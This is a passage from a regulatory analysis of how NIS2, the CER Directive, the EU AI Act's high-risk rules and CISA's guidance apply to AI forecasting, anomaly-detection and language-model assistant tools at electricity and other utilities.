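- policies on cryptography
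- staff security, access control and asset management
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate

Whether a security measure is proportionate depends on its cost, the state of the art, the company's size and exposure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. The directive defines a network and information system to include the data it stores or processes, so a company has to protect a model's weights as well as the server.

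A utility that buys the forecaster must consider the vendor's specific vulnerabilities, the overall quality of its products and its secure development procedures. The utility might ask who can alter the training data and how the vendor would detect tampering. This duty covers only direct suppliers. If the vendor of the assistant resells another company's language model, the company that trained the model is an indirect supplier, and the utility has no express duty to assess it. EU authorities can partly make up for this by assessing the risks in a whole supply chain, because utilities must take the results into account.

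A utility that builds its own anomaly detector takes over the security work a vendor would otherwise do. It has to protect the training data, control who can replace the weights and fix vulnerabilities in any open-source software it uses. If it buys a detector instead, the duty to maintain systems securely also covers updates. NIS2 has no equivalent of the five baseline elements in CIP-010, so new weights are covered even if the vendor keeps the old version number. An authority could ask why the utility accepted the new weights without checking them, though its strongest argument would be that someone might have tampered with them.

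Access control matters most for the assistant. The utility should limit which documents each employee can retrieve through the reading version and which equipment the commanding version can operate. NIS2 has no equivalent of CIP's 24-hour deadline for ending remote access, so the utility chooses its own procedures and has to defend them as proportionate. Through asset management, the utility should at least know which servers it has, including those at small plants, but the directive does not require it to record which of them run a learned model.

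This flexibility also makes cloud hosting easier. A European utility could let a hosted forecaster feed automatic dispatch without producing a baseline for each of the provider's machines. It would need to show that it had assessed the provider and could keep operating if the connection failed. For a hosted assistant that can open breakers, the strength of this safeguard depends heavily on how closely the national authority examines the utility's judgment of what is proportionate.

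### Directors and fines

Article 20 requires a company's management body to approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. National law must also make it possible to hold members of that body liable for the company's infringements. The directors of a utility that connects an assistant to its SCADA system therefore cannot leave the security risk entirely to the IT department. They do not have to approve each model, and the required training covers cybersecurity, not how to judge a model's accuracy.

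Authorities can inspect and audit essential entities at any time. For important entities, they act after receiving evidence or an indication of a breach. A medium-sized gas distributor could therefore have the same Article 21 duties as a national grid operator but go years without an inspection.

For essential entities, member states must set the maximum fine for breaching Article 21 at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. The percentage applies to the whole group's turnover, so an essential entity in a group with an annual turnover of €3 billion could face a fine of €60 million. If an essential entity ignores orders to correct a problem, authorities can also seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from exercising managerial functions. That sanction does not apply to public administration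 bodies.

### Designating critical entities

The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive deals with threats beyond cybersecurity, such as floods, accidents and sabotage. It replaced a 2008 directive that covered only energy and transport, according to DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026). Unlike NIS2, it has no size threshold, and member states decide company by company which ones it covers.

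Under Article 6 of the European Union's *CER directive* (2022), a state uses a national risk assessment and a strategy to identify critical companies. A company is critical if it provides an essential service, operates and has its critical infrastructure in that state, and an incident affecting it could cause significant disruption. The state judges the disruption by factors such as how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it and whether an alternative exists. A town's only water supplier could qualify even if it is small.

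The state must notify the company within a month of designating it. The company then has nine months to assess its own risks, and its duties to take resilience measures and report incidents start ten months after the notification. Designation also makes the company an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size, and can affect whether its AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

States had to identify their critical entities by July 17, 2026, but several had no CER law of their own in force by then. Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU* reports that in April the Commission took Bulgaria, Spain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to transpose the directive. Luxembourg's law took effect in May, and the Dutch law was due to take effect on August 15, a month after the deadline. Ireland transposed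 the directive in 2024 but was still identifying entities in 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *The EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive*. No EU-wide count of designated companies appears to be public, so it is unclear how many states met the deadline or how many utilities they chose.

### The network code for cross-border electricity

Electricity companies may also come under a network code, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366*, which the Commission adopted in March 2024. The code has been in force since June 13, 2024, and applies directly, without national laws, according to the web page *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)* by APG, Austria's transmission operator.

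The code resembles the CIP standards more than NIS2 does, because it grades companies by the consequences of an attack. The European Commission's *New network code on cybersecurity for EU electricity sector* explains that recurring risk assessments identify the companies whose digital processes have a high or critical impact on cross-border electricity flows. High-impact companies must meet minimum security requirements, and critical-impact companies must also meet advanced ones.

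A model's importance under the code depends on the process it supports. If a transmission operator uses the forecaster to plan how much power it can export the next day, an intruder who corrupted the forecast could disturb flows in two countries, so the forecaster might be part of a high-impact process. The same forecaster at an isolated island utility would have no cross-border effect.

### National laws and the proposed amendments

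Member states had until October 17, 2024, to write NIS2 into national law, and many were late. By June 25, 2026, 23 of the 27 had passed laws, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *NIS2 across the EU* (2026), although Austria's did not take effect until October 1. France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain had not. The European Commission referred all four to the Court of Justice on July 8 and asked for financial penalties, according to its *July infringements package* (2026).

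The Dutch parliament has since approved a law that covers around 8,000 organisations and was due to take effect on August 15, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*. Ireland still had no law in late August and faced a €2.8 million penalty plus daily fines, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026). Spain had published only a draft law by June.

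France's National Assembly passed its bill by 464 votes to 64 on November 17, but deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text. LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026) reports that the bill would raise the number of organisations with stronger cybersecurity duties from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. Until it becomes law, many French utilities will have no NIS2 duties for any of the three tools, while a similar company in Belgium already has them.

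The Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 on January 20, 2026, and the Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted them yet. According to Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, the changes would narrow the directive's scope, adjust how intensively authorities supervise companies and limit national differences in some areas, but leave the main risk-management duties materially unchanged. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026) would also simplify the rules on which country has jurisdiction. That could help a vendor that sells one hosted model to utilities in ten member states, but the vendor and the utilities would still have to make the same checks.

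### Whether a technology-neutral duty is enough for AI

The duties in NIS2 already cover the assistant, although legislators wrote them before utilities began using language models. They do not mention AI, and arguably do not need to. Companies must take account of the state of the art, so the expected measures should become stricter as people learn how to attack and defend models. The Commission can also set detailed technical requirements for the energy sector without amending the directive.

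That argument holds for security but not for accuracy, because of how the directive defines "incident" and "risk". An incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of a system's services. A risk is the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident. Only some of the ways the forecaster can fail fit these definitions.

| What goes wrong | Is it an incident under NIS2? |
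|---|---|
| An intruder alters the weather readings sent to the model | Yes, because the data has lost its integrity |
| The vendor's cloud stops responding | Yes, whether or not anyone attacked it |
| A faulty update makes the forecasts useless | Arguable |
| Households install heat pumps, and a model trained on older data underestimates winter demand | Probably not |

With the faulty update, an authority could argue that a service producing useless forecasts is not really available, and that Article 21's "all-hazards approach" covers accidents as well as attacks. The vendor would reply that the service ran normally and nobody corrupted its data. The heat-pump example leaves less room for argument, because the data could stay intact and the service online while the forecast was 500 MW too low every cold evening. The utility could meet every duty in Article 21 without finding out why.

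The CER Directive may cover some of these failures. Its definition of an incident includes any event that disrupts an essential service, or could significantly disrupt it, whether or not data is affected. If bad forecasts could leave a region short of power, a critical entity should arguably consider them in its risk assessment. But the directive leaves cybersecurity to NIS2, so two national authorities might each regard a model's failure as the other's responsibility. Companies that no state has designated as critical would not have to do the risk assessment.

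NIS2 sets only a minimum, so a member state could go further. For instance, it could require utilities to test every new set of weights before use to protect against tampering. Such tests would also catch many accidental errors. The January proposal could restrict that freedom if its limits on national differences extend to Article 21.

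## The EU AI Act: when infrastructure AI is a "safety component"

NIS2 requires a utility to protect its forecasting model from intruders, but not to check that the forecasts are accurate. The EU's AI Act does require some AI systems to be accurate. It places duties on the companies that supply AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers").

All three example tools are AI systems under the Act. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the European Commission's guidelines on that term include estimating energy consumption from smart-meter data and weather forecasts as an example. But the Commission also says in the guidelines that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and whether a utility's tool is high-risk usually depends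 on whether it is a "safety component".

### The route to high-risk status

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as some pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside assessment. Utilities seldom buy their models in that form, so whether most of their tools are high-risk depends on Article 6(2), which classifies the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk. Point 2 of that annex covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running electricity, gas, water and heating supply, road traffic, and "critical digital infrastructure".

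The list omits oil and hydrogen. A leak detector can therefore be high-risk under point 2 on a gas pipeline but not on an oil pipeline. PHMSA's testing rules for leak-detection software, by contrast, cover oil but not gas.

Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, distinguishes a route based on a system's purpose from one based on the consequences of its failure. The second route can cover systems that nobody designed with safety in mind.

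According to Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, these components are regulated because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic activity. The recital describes them as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A factory's emergency stop button fits this description, because it protects workers but the factory can run without it. The recital's examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. It excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

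### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission was due to publish guidelines on high-risk systems by February 2, 2026, according to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It published a draft on May 19. Comments were open until July 23, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version yet, but the Florence School of Regulation expects one by the end of 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them.

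In McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm counts three conditions in the draft, all of which a system must meet:

1. The provider intends it as a safety component.
2. That use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
3. The organisation using it is one that a member state has designated as a critical entity.

Because of the third condition, the same pressure-monitoring model could be high-risk at one city's water company but not at another's. The vendor may not know whether a customer's use is high-risk, since operators do not have to disclose their designation. The Commission responds that operators can require a compliant system in their contracts.

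This condition has a weak basis in the law. In Annex III, the word "critical" appears before "digital infrastructure", not before the supply of water or electricity. The CER Directive also defines critical infrastructure by whether an essential service needs it, not by whether a state has designated its owner. A court could therefore reject the condition, which would bring many more utilities within point 2.

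The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also narrow the idea of a safety component. An AI system qualifies only if it performs one of six functions:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm or damage
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection that would directly create such a risk if the operator neglected it
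- preventing harm, for example by stopping equipment from starting when it behaves abnormally
- controlling or limiting harm, for example by adjusting how the equipment runs
- mitigating the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function

The Commission's main test for a safety component is whether the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Tools that only inform, support, organise or optimise do not qualify.

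Under the Commission's approach, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The CIP standards disregard redundancy, which suits a security rule. The Commission's approach makes more sense for accidental errors, provided that the backup does not rely on the same faulty sensors.

According to the Commission, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve each output, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a grid or a pipeline does more than preparatory work.

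### Where the examples fall

The table gives seven examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that accompanies the draft.

| Example | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water network | Yes | It meets the definition, and Recital 55 mentions pressure monitoring |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It meets the definition |
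| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None beyond the description |
| Demand forecasting to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines | No | It does not directly control safety functions, and existing safety systems work independently |
| Outage warnings to a grid control centre | No | They are one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
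| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

The sewage example shows that a system can be a safety component even if it only makes predictions. The classification seems to depend on whether it predicts a physical hazard, such as contaminated drinking water, or a quantity that staff use for planning, such as tomorrow's demand. On that basis, the forecaster is not high-risk.

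The gas pipeline example is harder to reconcile with the six functions, because one of them is detecting worn parts that need maintenance. The Commission relies on the independent safety systems, which would presumably catch a failing pipe that the model missed. That reasoning holds only if those systems are good enough. If an operator cut back its physical inspections because it trusted the model, safety would depend more on the model, and the case for calling it high-risk would be much stronger.

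The Commission's reasoning is partly inconsistent. It excludes a predictive maintenance tool for roads partly because the system "can function without it", but Recital 55 treats that as a normal feature of a safety component. The Commission follows the recital when it includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, comparing it to an emergency button because the bridge's managers do not need it.

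The reading assistant resembles one of the excluded examples for digital infrastructure, a tool that lets staff query a technical guide for network maintenance. However, a live translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because it lets drivers and the control centre understand each other. A utility that relied on the assistant to give crews the correct switching order during an emergency would be using it for a similar purpose. The Commission would probably still exclude the assistant as informational, but the translation example makes that less certain.

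### Similar detectors, different answers

The Commission classifies an anomaly detector for the electricity grid as high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but not if a human operator checks its findings in order to "enrich the decision-making process". It is difficult to see how an operator could distinguish supporting a decision from enriching the process of making it.

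Timing explains only part of the difference. The Commission describes the excluded detector's output as a possible basis for future improvements, so engineers might study it weeks later. But the outage-warning system is also excluded, even though it sends live warnings to staff who may shift load in response.

Other safeguards do not explain the difference either. The Commission excludes outage warnings partly because they are one of several safety measures, but so is almost any detector on a grid with protective relays. The operator's role cannot explain it, because the Commission itself holds that human involvement does not affect classification.

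The Commission adds that a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage. That is true of false alarms, but a detector can also miss a real problem, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did before the 2003 blackout.

The provider's description of the product may decide the classification. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor could sell two identical autoencoders, describing one as a tool that "supports shutdown decisions" and the other as one that "gives additional early warnings". Only the first is clearly high-risk under the draft, so vendors have a reason to describe their products modestly.

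### The 15-minute forecast

The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for example at 15-minute intervals, under human supervision. An imbalance is a gap between the electricity producers supply and the electricity customers use. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead companies in the market, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it finds no "direct link between the system and potential harm".

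Suppose a region is about to be 300 MW short of power, but the model predicts a surplus of 300 MW. Power plants that follow the forecast cut their output by 300 MW, so the shortfall doubles to 600 MW. Normally, automatic reserves would cover the shortfall within minutes and no customer would notice. Several other things would have to go wrong before anyone was harmed, which is the best argument for the Commission's answer.

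But an indirect harm can still be likely. If the reserves were already in use on a very cold evening, the grid operator might have to disconnect customers. The physical integrity of the grid is also a poor measure of that harm. Relays could disconnect every line before it overheated, leaving the equipment undamaged while people lost heating or the use of medical devices at home. Recital 55 addresses this kind of large-scale danger, and it mentions the health and safety of people as an alternative to the integrity of the infrastructure.

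### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on July 27, after the Commission published its draft. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation and convenience.

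These changes narrow the purpose-based test for a safety component, but legislators kept the test based on consequences. Under Article 6(1b), a system still qualifies if its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety", even if it is otherwise an optimisation or convenience tool. The Commission's requirement that a safety component serve one of six protective functions does not fit this provision well. To keep excluding the imbalance forecast, the Commission would have to argue that a failure would not endanger anyone, not just that the forecast has no safety function.

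A provider could argue that Annex III covers only systems *intended* as safety components, so an unintended danger is not enough to bring a system within it. That reading would give Article 6(1b) little effect for infrastructure, although legislators wrote it to apply throughout the Act. The final guidelines will need to address this.

The difference matters most for the commanding assistant, as the table below shows. In the table, the user is an electricity company that a member state has designated as critical.

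| Tool | Under the Commission's draft | Under Article 6(1b) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster read by staff | No | Probably not |
| Forecaster feeding automatic dispatch | Probably not | Arguable |
| Advisory anomaly detector | Depends on its stated purpose | Depends on what else would catch a missed fault |
| Tripping anomaly detector | Yes | Yes |
| Reading assistant | Probably not | Probably not |
| Commanding assistant | Probably not, unless it performs a safety function | Probably |

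The assistant that issues commands is meant to save staff time, so it may perform none of the six functions. But a wrong command could energise a line while a crew was repairing it, so the assistant is more dangerous than many tools that have a safety function. If the utility connected the assistant to the anomaly detector so that it opened breakers when an alarm sounded, the Commission would treat the two as one system and assess what they do together.

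### The detector's path through the high-risk duties

If a vendor sells the advisory anomaly detector to a designated transmission operator as an aid to shutdown decisions, the vendor is the provider and has most of the duties.

Under Article 9, the vendor must identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them and keep doing so for as long as the detector is in use. The risks would include missed faults, frequent false alarms and foreseeable misuse, such as an operator raising the alarm threshold to reduce the number of alarms. The vendor must also test the detector against measures defined in advance. For example, the vendor might require the detector to find 95% of simulated faults while raising no more than three false alarms a day.

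Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the place where the customer will use the system. A detector trained only on a southern grid with a lot of solar power might mistake the normal winter evening peak in Finland for a fault. The vendor would have to find and address that gap before selling the detector there.

Article 11 requires the vendor to write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date, and Article 12 requires the detector to log events automatically. These logs would help fill the gap in utilities' records that Wilden reported.

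Under Article 13, the vendor must give the utility instructions that state the detector's accuracy and known limitations. If the detector is unreliable while crews are reconnecting lines after a storm, the vendor should disclose this in the instructions so that the control room knows in advance.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system, and the provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. These requirements go well beyond the NERC operating standards, but neither Article 14 nor those standards specifically require anyone to measure how often operators catch the detector's mistakes. The tripping version acts too fast for a person to approve each trip, so people would oversee it by reviewing past trips and switching it off if necessary.

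Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including protection against corrupted training data. A vendor therefore cannot ignore a detector that grows less accurate as the grid changes. The same duty would be useful for the forecaster, but the forecaster is probably not high-risk.

Article 17 requires the vendor to have a quality management system, including procedures for handling modifications. The vendor assesses its own compliance, because among the uses in Annex III only some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body. The utility and the public therefore depend on the vendor's honesty and competence unless a national authority investigates.

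The Act deals with model updates better than CIP-010 does. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the vendor did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If retraining on other customers' data cut the detector's success rate from 95% to 80%, the vendor could not treat the update as routine just because it was still called version 4.2. A vendor can plan for monthly retraining from the start and avoid a new assessment each time, but it must document the planned changes and keep the detector accurate.

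The utility's duties as deployer are lighter. Under Article 26, it must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the detector performs. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell workers before it introduces the system at their workplace. If it has reason to think the detector has become dangerous, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using it. A failure that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure requires a report within two days. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

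A utility that builds its own detector is both provider and deployer. A utility can also become the provider of a product it bought if it changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, as could happen if it connected a general-purpose assistant to its safety controls. The Digital Omnibus then requires the original vendor to supply documentation and technical access, unless the vendor clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Many vendors will probably add that restriction to their terms, and the utility would then have to document a model without help from the company that trained it.

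### The new timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the duties for regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to the IAPP.

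Legislators blamed the delay mainly on missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The standards are useful because authorities presume that a provider who follows them complies with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. A vendor today would have no official European benchmark for proving its detector's accuracy.

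Systems already on the market before December 2, 2027 are subject to the high-risk requirements only if their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers a whole type and model, not just the units already installed. If a vendor lawfully sells one detector in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model for years without meeting the requirements, provided the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. It is unclear whether a town-owned water company counts as a public authority for this purpose.

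This gives vendors a reason to put products on the market before the deadline and then leave them unchanged. That could be harmful, because a detector that is never updated becomes less accurate as the grid changes. The European Union does not specify whether retraining a detector without changing its software counts as a significant change in design. If retraining counts, some vendors may put off useful updates to keep the exemption. Otherwise, a detector could behave quite differently from the one sold in 2027 and still be exempt.

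### How narrow the definition should be

Legislators defended the narrower wording of the Digital Omnibus by arguing that the old definition was unclear and could classify systems as high-risk without good reason. A provider of a high-risk system must pay for documentation, testing and quality management. If these costs applied to every demand-forecasting tool, small vendors might leave the market and some utilities would keep older, less accurate tools, which could make the grid less safe. Optimisation tools also usually work above several layers of protection, which remain in place when a model gives bad advice.

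The Florence School of Regulation reports that researchers and companies have often criticised the definition as too narrow, even before the Digital Omnibus. One of their examples is demand-side management, in which a company shifts customers' electricity use to suit the grid. Suppose a model controls 200,000 heat pumps that draw 3 kilowatts each. Its purpose is to save money, so it looks like an optimisation tool, and the six functions do not readily cover it, even though a bad update could switch 600 megawatts on or off at once.

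A narrow definition matters more because those harmed cannot always easily recover the cost. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI. Its revised rules on defective products now cover software, but the Florence School notes that they do not cover damage to the electricity network from a malfunctioning AI system. A grid company would have to rely on national liability law, which varies by member state.

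The argument for a narrow definition is convincing for a forecast that staff read and can check against live demand. It is much weaker for tools that control equipment, including the heat-pump model and the assistant that issues commands, because their makers can truthfully say that the tools are not intended for safety. Article 6(1b) gives the Commission a way to include such tools without including every forecast. The Commission could ask what harm a tool can do to equipment or people when it fails, and whether an independent safeguard would stop that harm in time.

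## CISA's guidance on AI in industrial control systems

The AI Act's high-risk duties probably do not apply to the forecaster or the reading assistant, and the North American grid standards seldom require anyone to test whether a model works. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, offers advice on both tools but cannot make utilities follow it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is a 25-page guide for infrastructure operators, issued in December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies state that following the guide is voluntary.

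### Language models and safety decisions

The first of the guide's four principles is to understand AI and its risks. CISA places AI tools within the Purdue model, a common way to divide an industrial network into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, SCADA and operators' screens at level 2, and site-wide systems that store data and support operations at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the control network.

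The anomaly detector fits this pattern because the version that trips equipment could run in a level 1 controller and the advisory version could run beside the SCADA system. The read-only assistant also fits if it stays on the business network, but the one that issues commands does not, because it gives a language model a path from the business network to the breakers.

CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because they can invent plausible but false answers. It uses "safety" to mean physical safety but doesn't define a safety decision. An assistant that chooses which breaker to open while a crew is working nearby is surely making one. The case of the reading assistant is less clear. If it invents a wrong switching order and a crew follows it, a person has formally made the decision, but somebody can still be injured.

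To address misplaced trust, CISA recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. For a switching order, the obvious check is the approved written procedure, but consulting it takes up much of the time the assistant was meant to save.

### One-way data and vendor contracts

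Under the second principle, an operator should first ask whether an established tool would do instead of AI. CISA gives the fictional example of a company whose model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare.

If the company goes ahead, CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent connection back in. The forecasting system can work this way when staff read its output on an office screen, because the control network only has to send out demand readings. An intruder in the vendor's cloud could corrupt the forecast but could not use the link to reach a breaker.

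Automatic dispatch complicates this design because the forecast has to re-enter the control network. The utility could let in only one number every five minutes and reject any that differed from current demand by more than, say, 10%. A filter like this would not make the commanding assistant equally safe, because the assistant's purpose is to send instructions into that network.

CISA also advises operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models that outside companies host. The data it most wants protected includes network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams, which stay useful to attackers for years. The reading assistant would need these documents to be worth having. The CIP standards let a utility load them into a hosted assistant if it manages access properly, but CISA's advice is stricter and favours running the model on the utility's own servers.

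For products with built-in AI, CISA suggests negotiating contracts that settle:

- what the AI features do and where the vendor hosts the models
- whether the vendor may train on the operator's data
- whether the product can work without a constant link to the vendor's cloud
- when the operator can switch the AI features off
- whether the vendor will report signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action

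The last item would help with the anomaly detector that flags routine switching as a fault after retraining. A vendor that learned of the problem from one customer would have to warn the others, even without an attack. But Stewart and colleagues found that a small utility often can't get a vendor to change its terms, and CISA offers no model contract that several utilities could insist on together.

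### Testing and drift

The third principle concerns governance and testing. CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for tests, then on more realistic setups that include real hardware, and only then in production. For the retrained detector, engineers could replay a month of recorded measurements on a spare server. They would see the false alarms and could reject the weights before the detector disconnected a line.

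Drift is the loss of accuracy when conditions change from those in the training data, as when households install heat pumps and winter demand rises. CISA advises operators to monitor for drift and to set thresholds at which they return to a non-AI system. A utility with 5,000 MW of evening demand might return to its older statistical forecast whenever the AI model's average error over a week exceeded 4%, or 200 MW.

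CISA also tells operators to keep refining models with new data, which is harder to reconcile with careful testing because a detector retrained every week also needs testing every week. CISA lets each operator decide how often to update and how much error to tolerate. This is reasonable in a guide for every sector, but an operator could follow it and still set thresholds too loose to be useful.

### Oversight and manual operation

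Under the fourth principle, CISA asks operators to list their AI components, log the inputs and outputs, and compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. The logs should also identify the AI separately from any human user, which would keep its actions from appearing under an employee's name.

CISA wants a person involved in critical decisions and advises limiting active control by AI without one. It warns that errors in such systems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA evidently does not intend to ban such control, because it also lists models inside local controllers that help keep equipment in a safe state. Taken literally, though, its advice rules out the tripping detector, because nobody can approve a trip in a fraction of a second. For a detector that fast, the useful parts of the advice are the recommendations to use fixed safety thresholds and a second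 sensor.

Operators should also plan how to bypass a failed AI system and return to ordinary automation or manual control. Manual control may be hard to sustain. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) relays a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Losing one model is a much smaller failure than losing all automation, and a utility that keeps its old forecasting method can return to it if the new one fails. The survey result is more worrying for a company that retires the old method to save money.

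### Where the advice goes beyond the binding rules

| CISA's advice | Nearest binding rule | What the advice adds |
|---|---|---|
| List AI components | CIP-010 software baseline at medium- and high-impact sites | Covers the model itself, at sites of any size |
| Get notice of unreliable AI from the vendor | CIP-013 plans for notice of security incidents and vulnerabilities | Covers errors that involve no attacker |
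| Monitor drift and set a point for switching back | NERC's quality criteria for grid assessments; PHMSA's leak-detector tests | Covers the forecaster, and the months between scheduled tests |
| Push data out of the control network | CIP and TSA limits on outside connections | Favours one direction of traffic |
| Log the AI under its own identity | CIP-004 reviews of accounts and privileges | Separates an agent's actions from an employee's |
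| Plan for the AI to fail | NIS2 business continuity; PHMSA's yearly test of communications for manual operation | Names the loss of an AI tool as an event to plan for |

The AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems from December 2027, but CISA's advice already applies to all three tools.

### Earlier and later guidance

CISA led the work on the Department of Homeland Security's first AI guidelines for infrastructure operators, published in April 2024, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. In November 2024 the department added a voluntary framework that divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, operators, civil society and government. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the framework advises operators to involve people in consequential decisions and executives in key ones,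 and to be open with the public about the use of AI. This advice is sound but too general to settle how a forecasting model should connect to a control network, and the 2025 principles are far more useful to an engineer.

CISA has since published two guides that are relevant to the assistant. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026), one issued in April 2026 covers "zero trust" in OT, an approach in which a network keeps checking each user's identity and context instead of trusting whoever is already inside. Under this approach, an assistant with a valid login would still need permission for each kind of command.

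In May, CISA and agencies from four allied countries published 30 pages of guidance on AI agents, which Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes as their first joint cybersecurity guidance on the subject. The agencies recommend that organisations never give agents broad access to critical systems and use them only for low-risk tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). That advice concerns IT environments, but the same caution seems to rule out letting an agent operate a utility's breakers.

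Other recent publications cover attackers who use AI. In August, federal agencies warned that AI-generated scripts were probing a common type of Siemens industrial controller, according to Bureaucracy Times' *AI-Assisted Scripts Are Probing U.S. Industrial Control Systems* (2026). CISA then published a guide to defending against AI tools that find flaws and break into networks at machine speed. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) notes that these tools target known flaws and weak configurations, so ordinary patching still helps.

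### How voluntary advice can become binding

A customer can make guidance binding by writing it into a contract. The US Department of Defense does this with NIST's Special Publication 800-171, which lists security practices that its contractors must follow if they hold certain sensitive information. A utility could do the same with CISA's list of vendor terms. A vendor that then retrained a model without notice would be in breach of contract.

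Insurers can have a similar effect through the questions they ask. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two companies agreed to rescind the policy. If an insurer asked a utility whether it could run without its AI tools, a false answer could likewise put the utility's coverage at risk.

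Auditors can also raise expectations without changing a rule, as FERC's staff did with their 2026 findings on AI tools. A utility that ignores the voluntary practices the staff recommended can expect the next audit team to ask about them.

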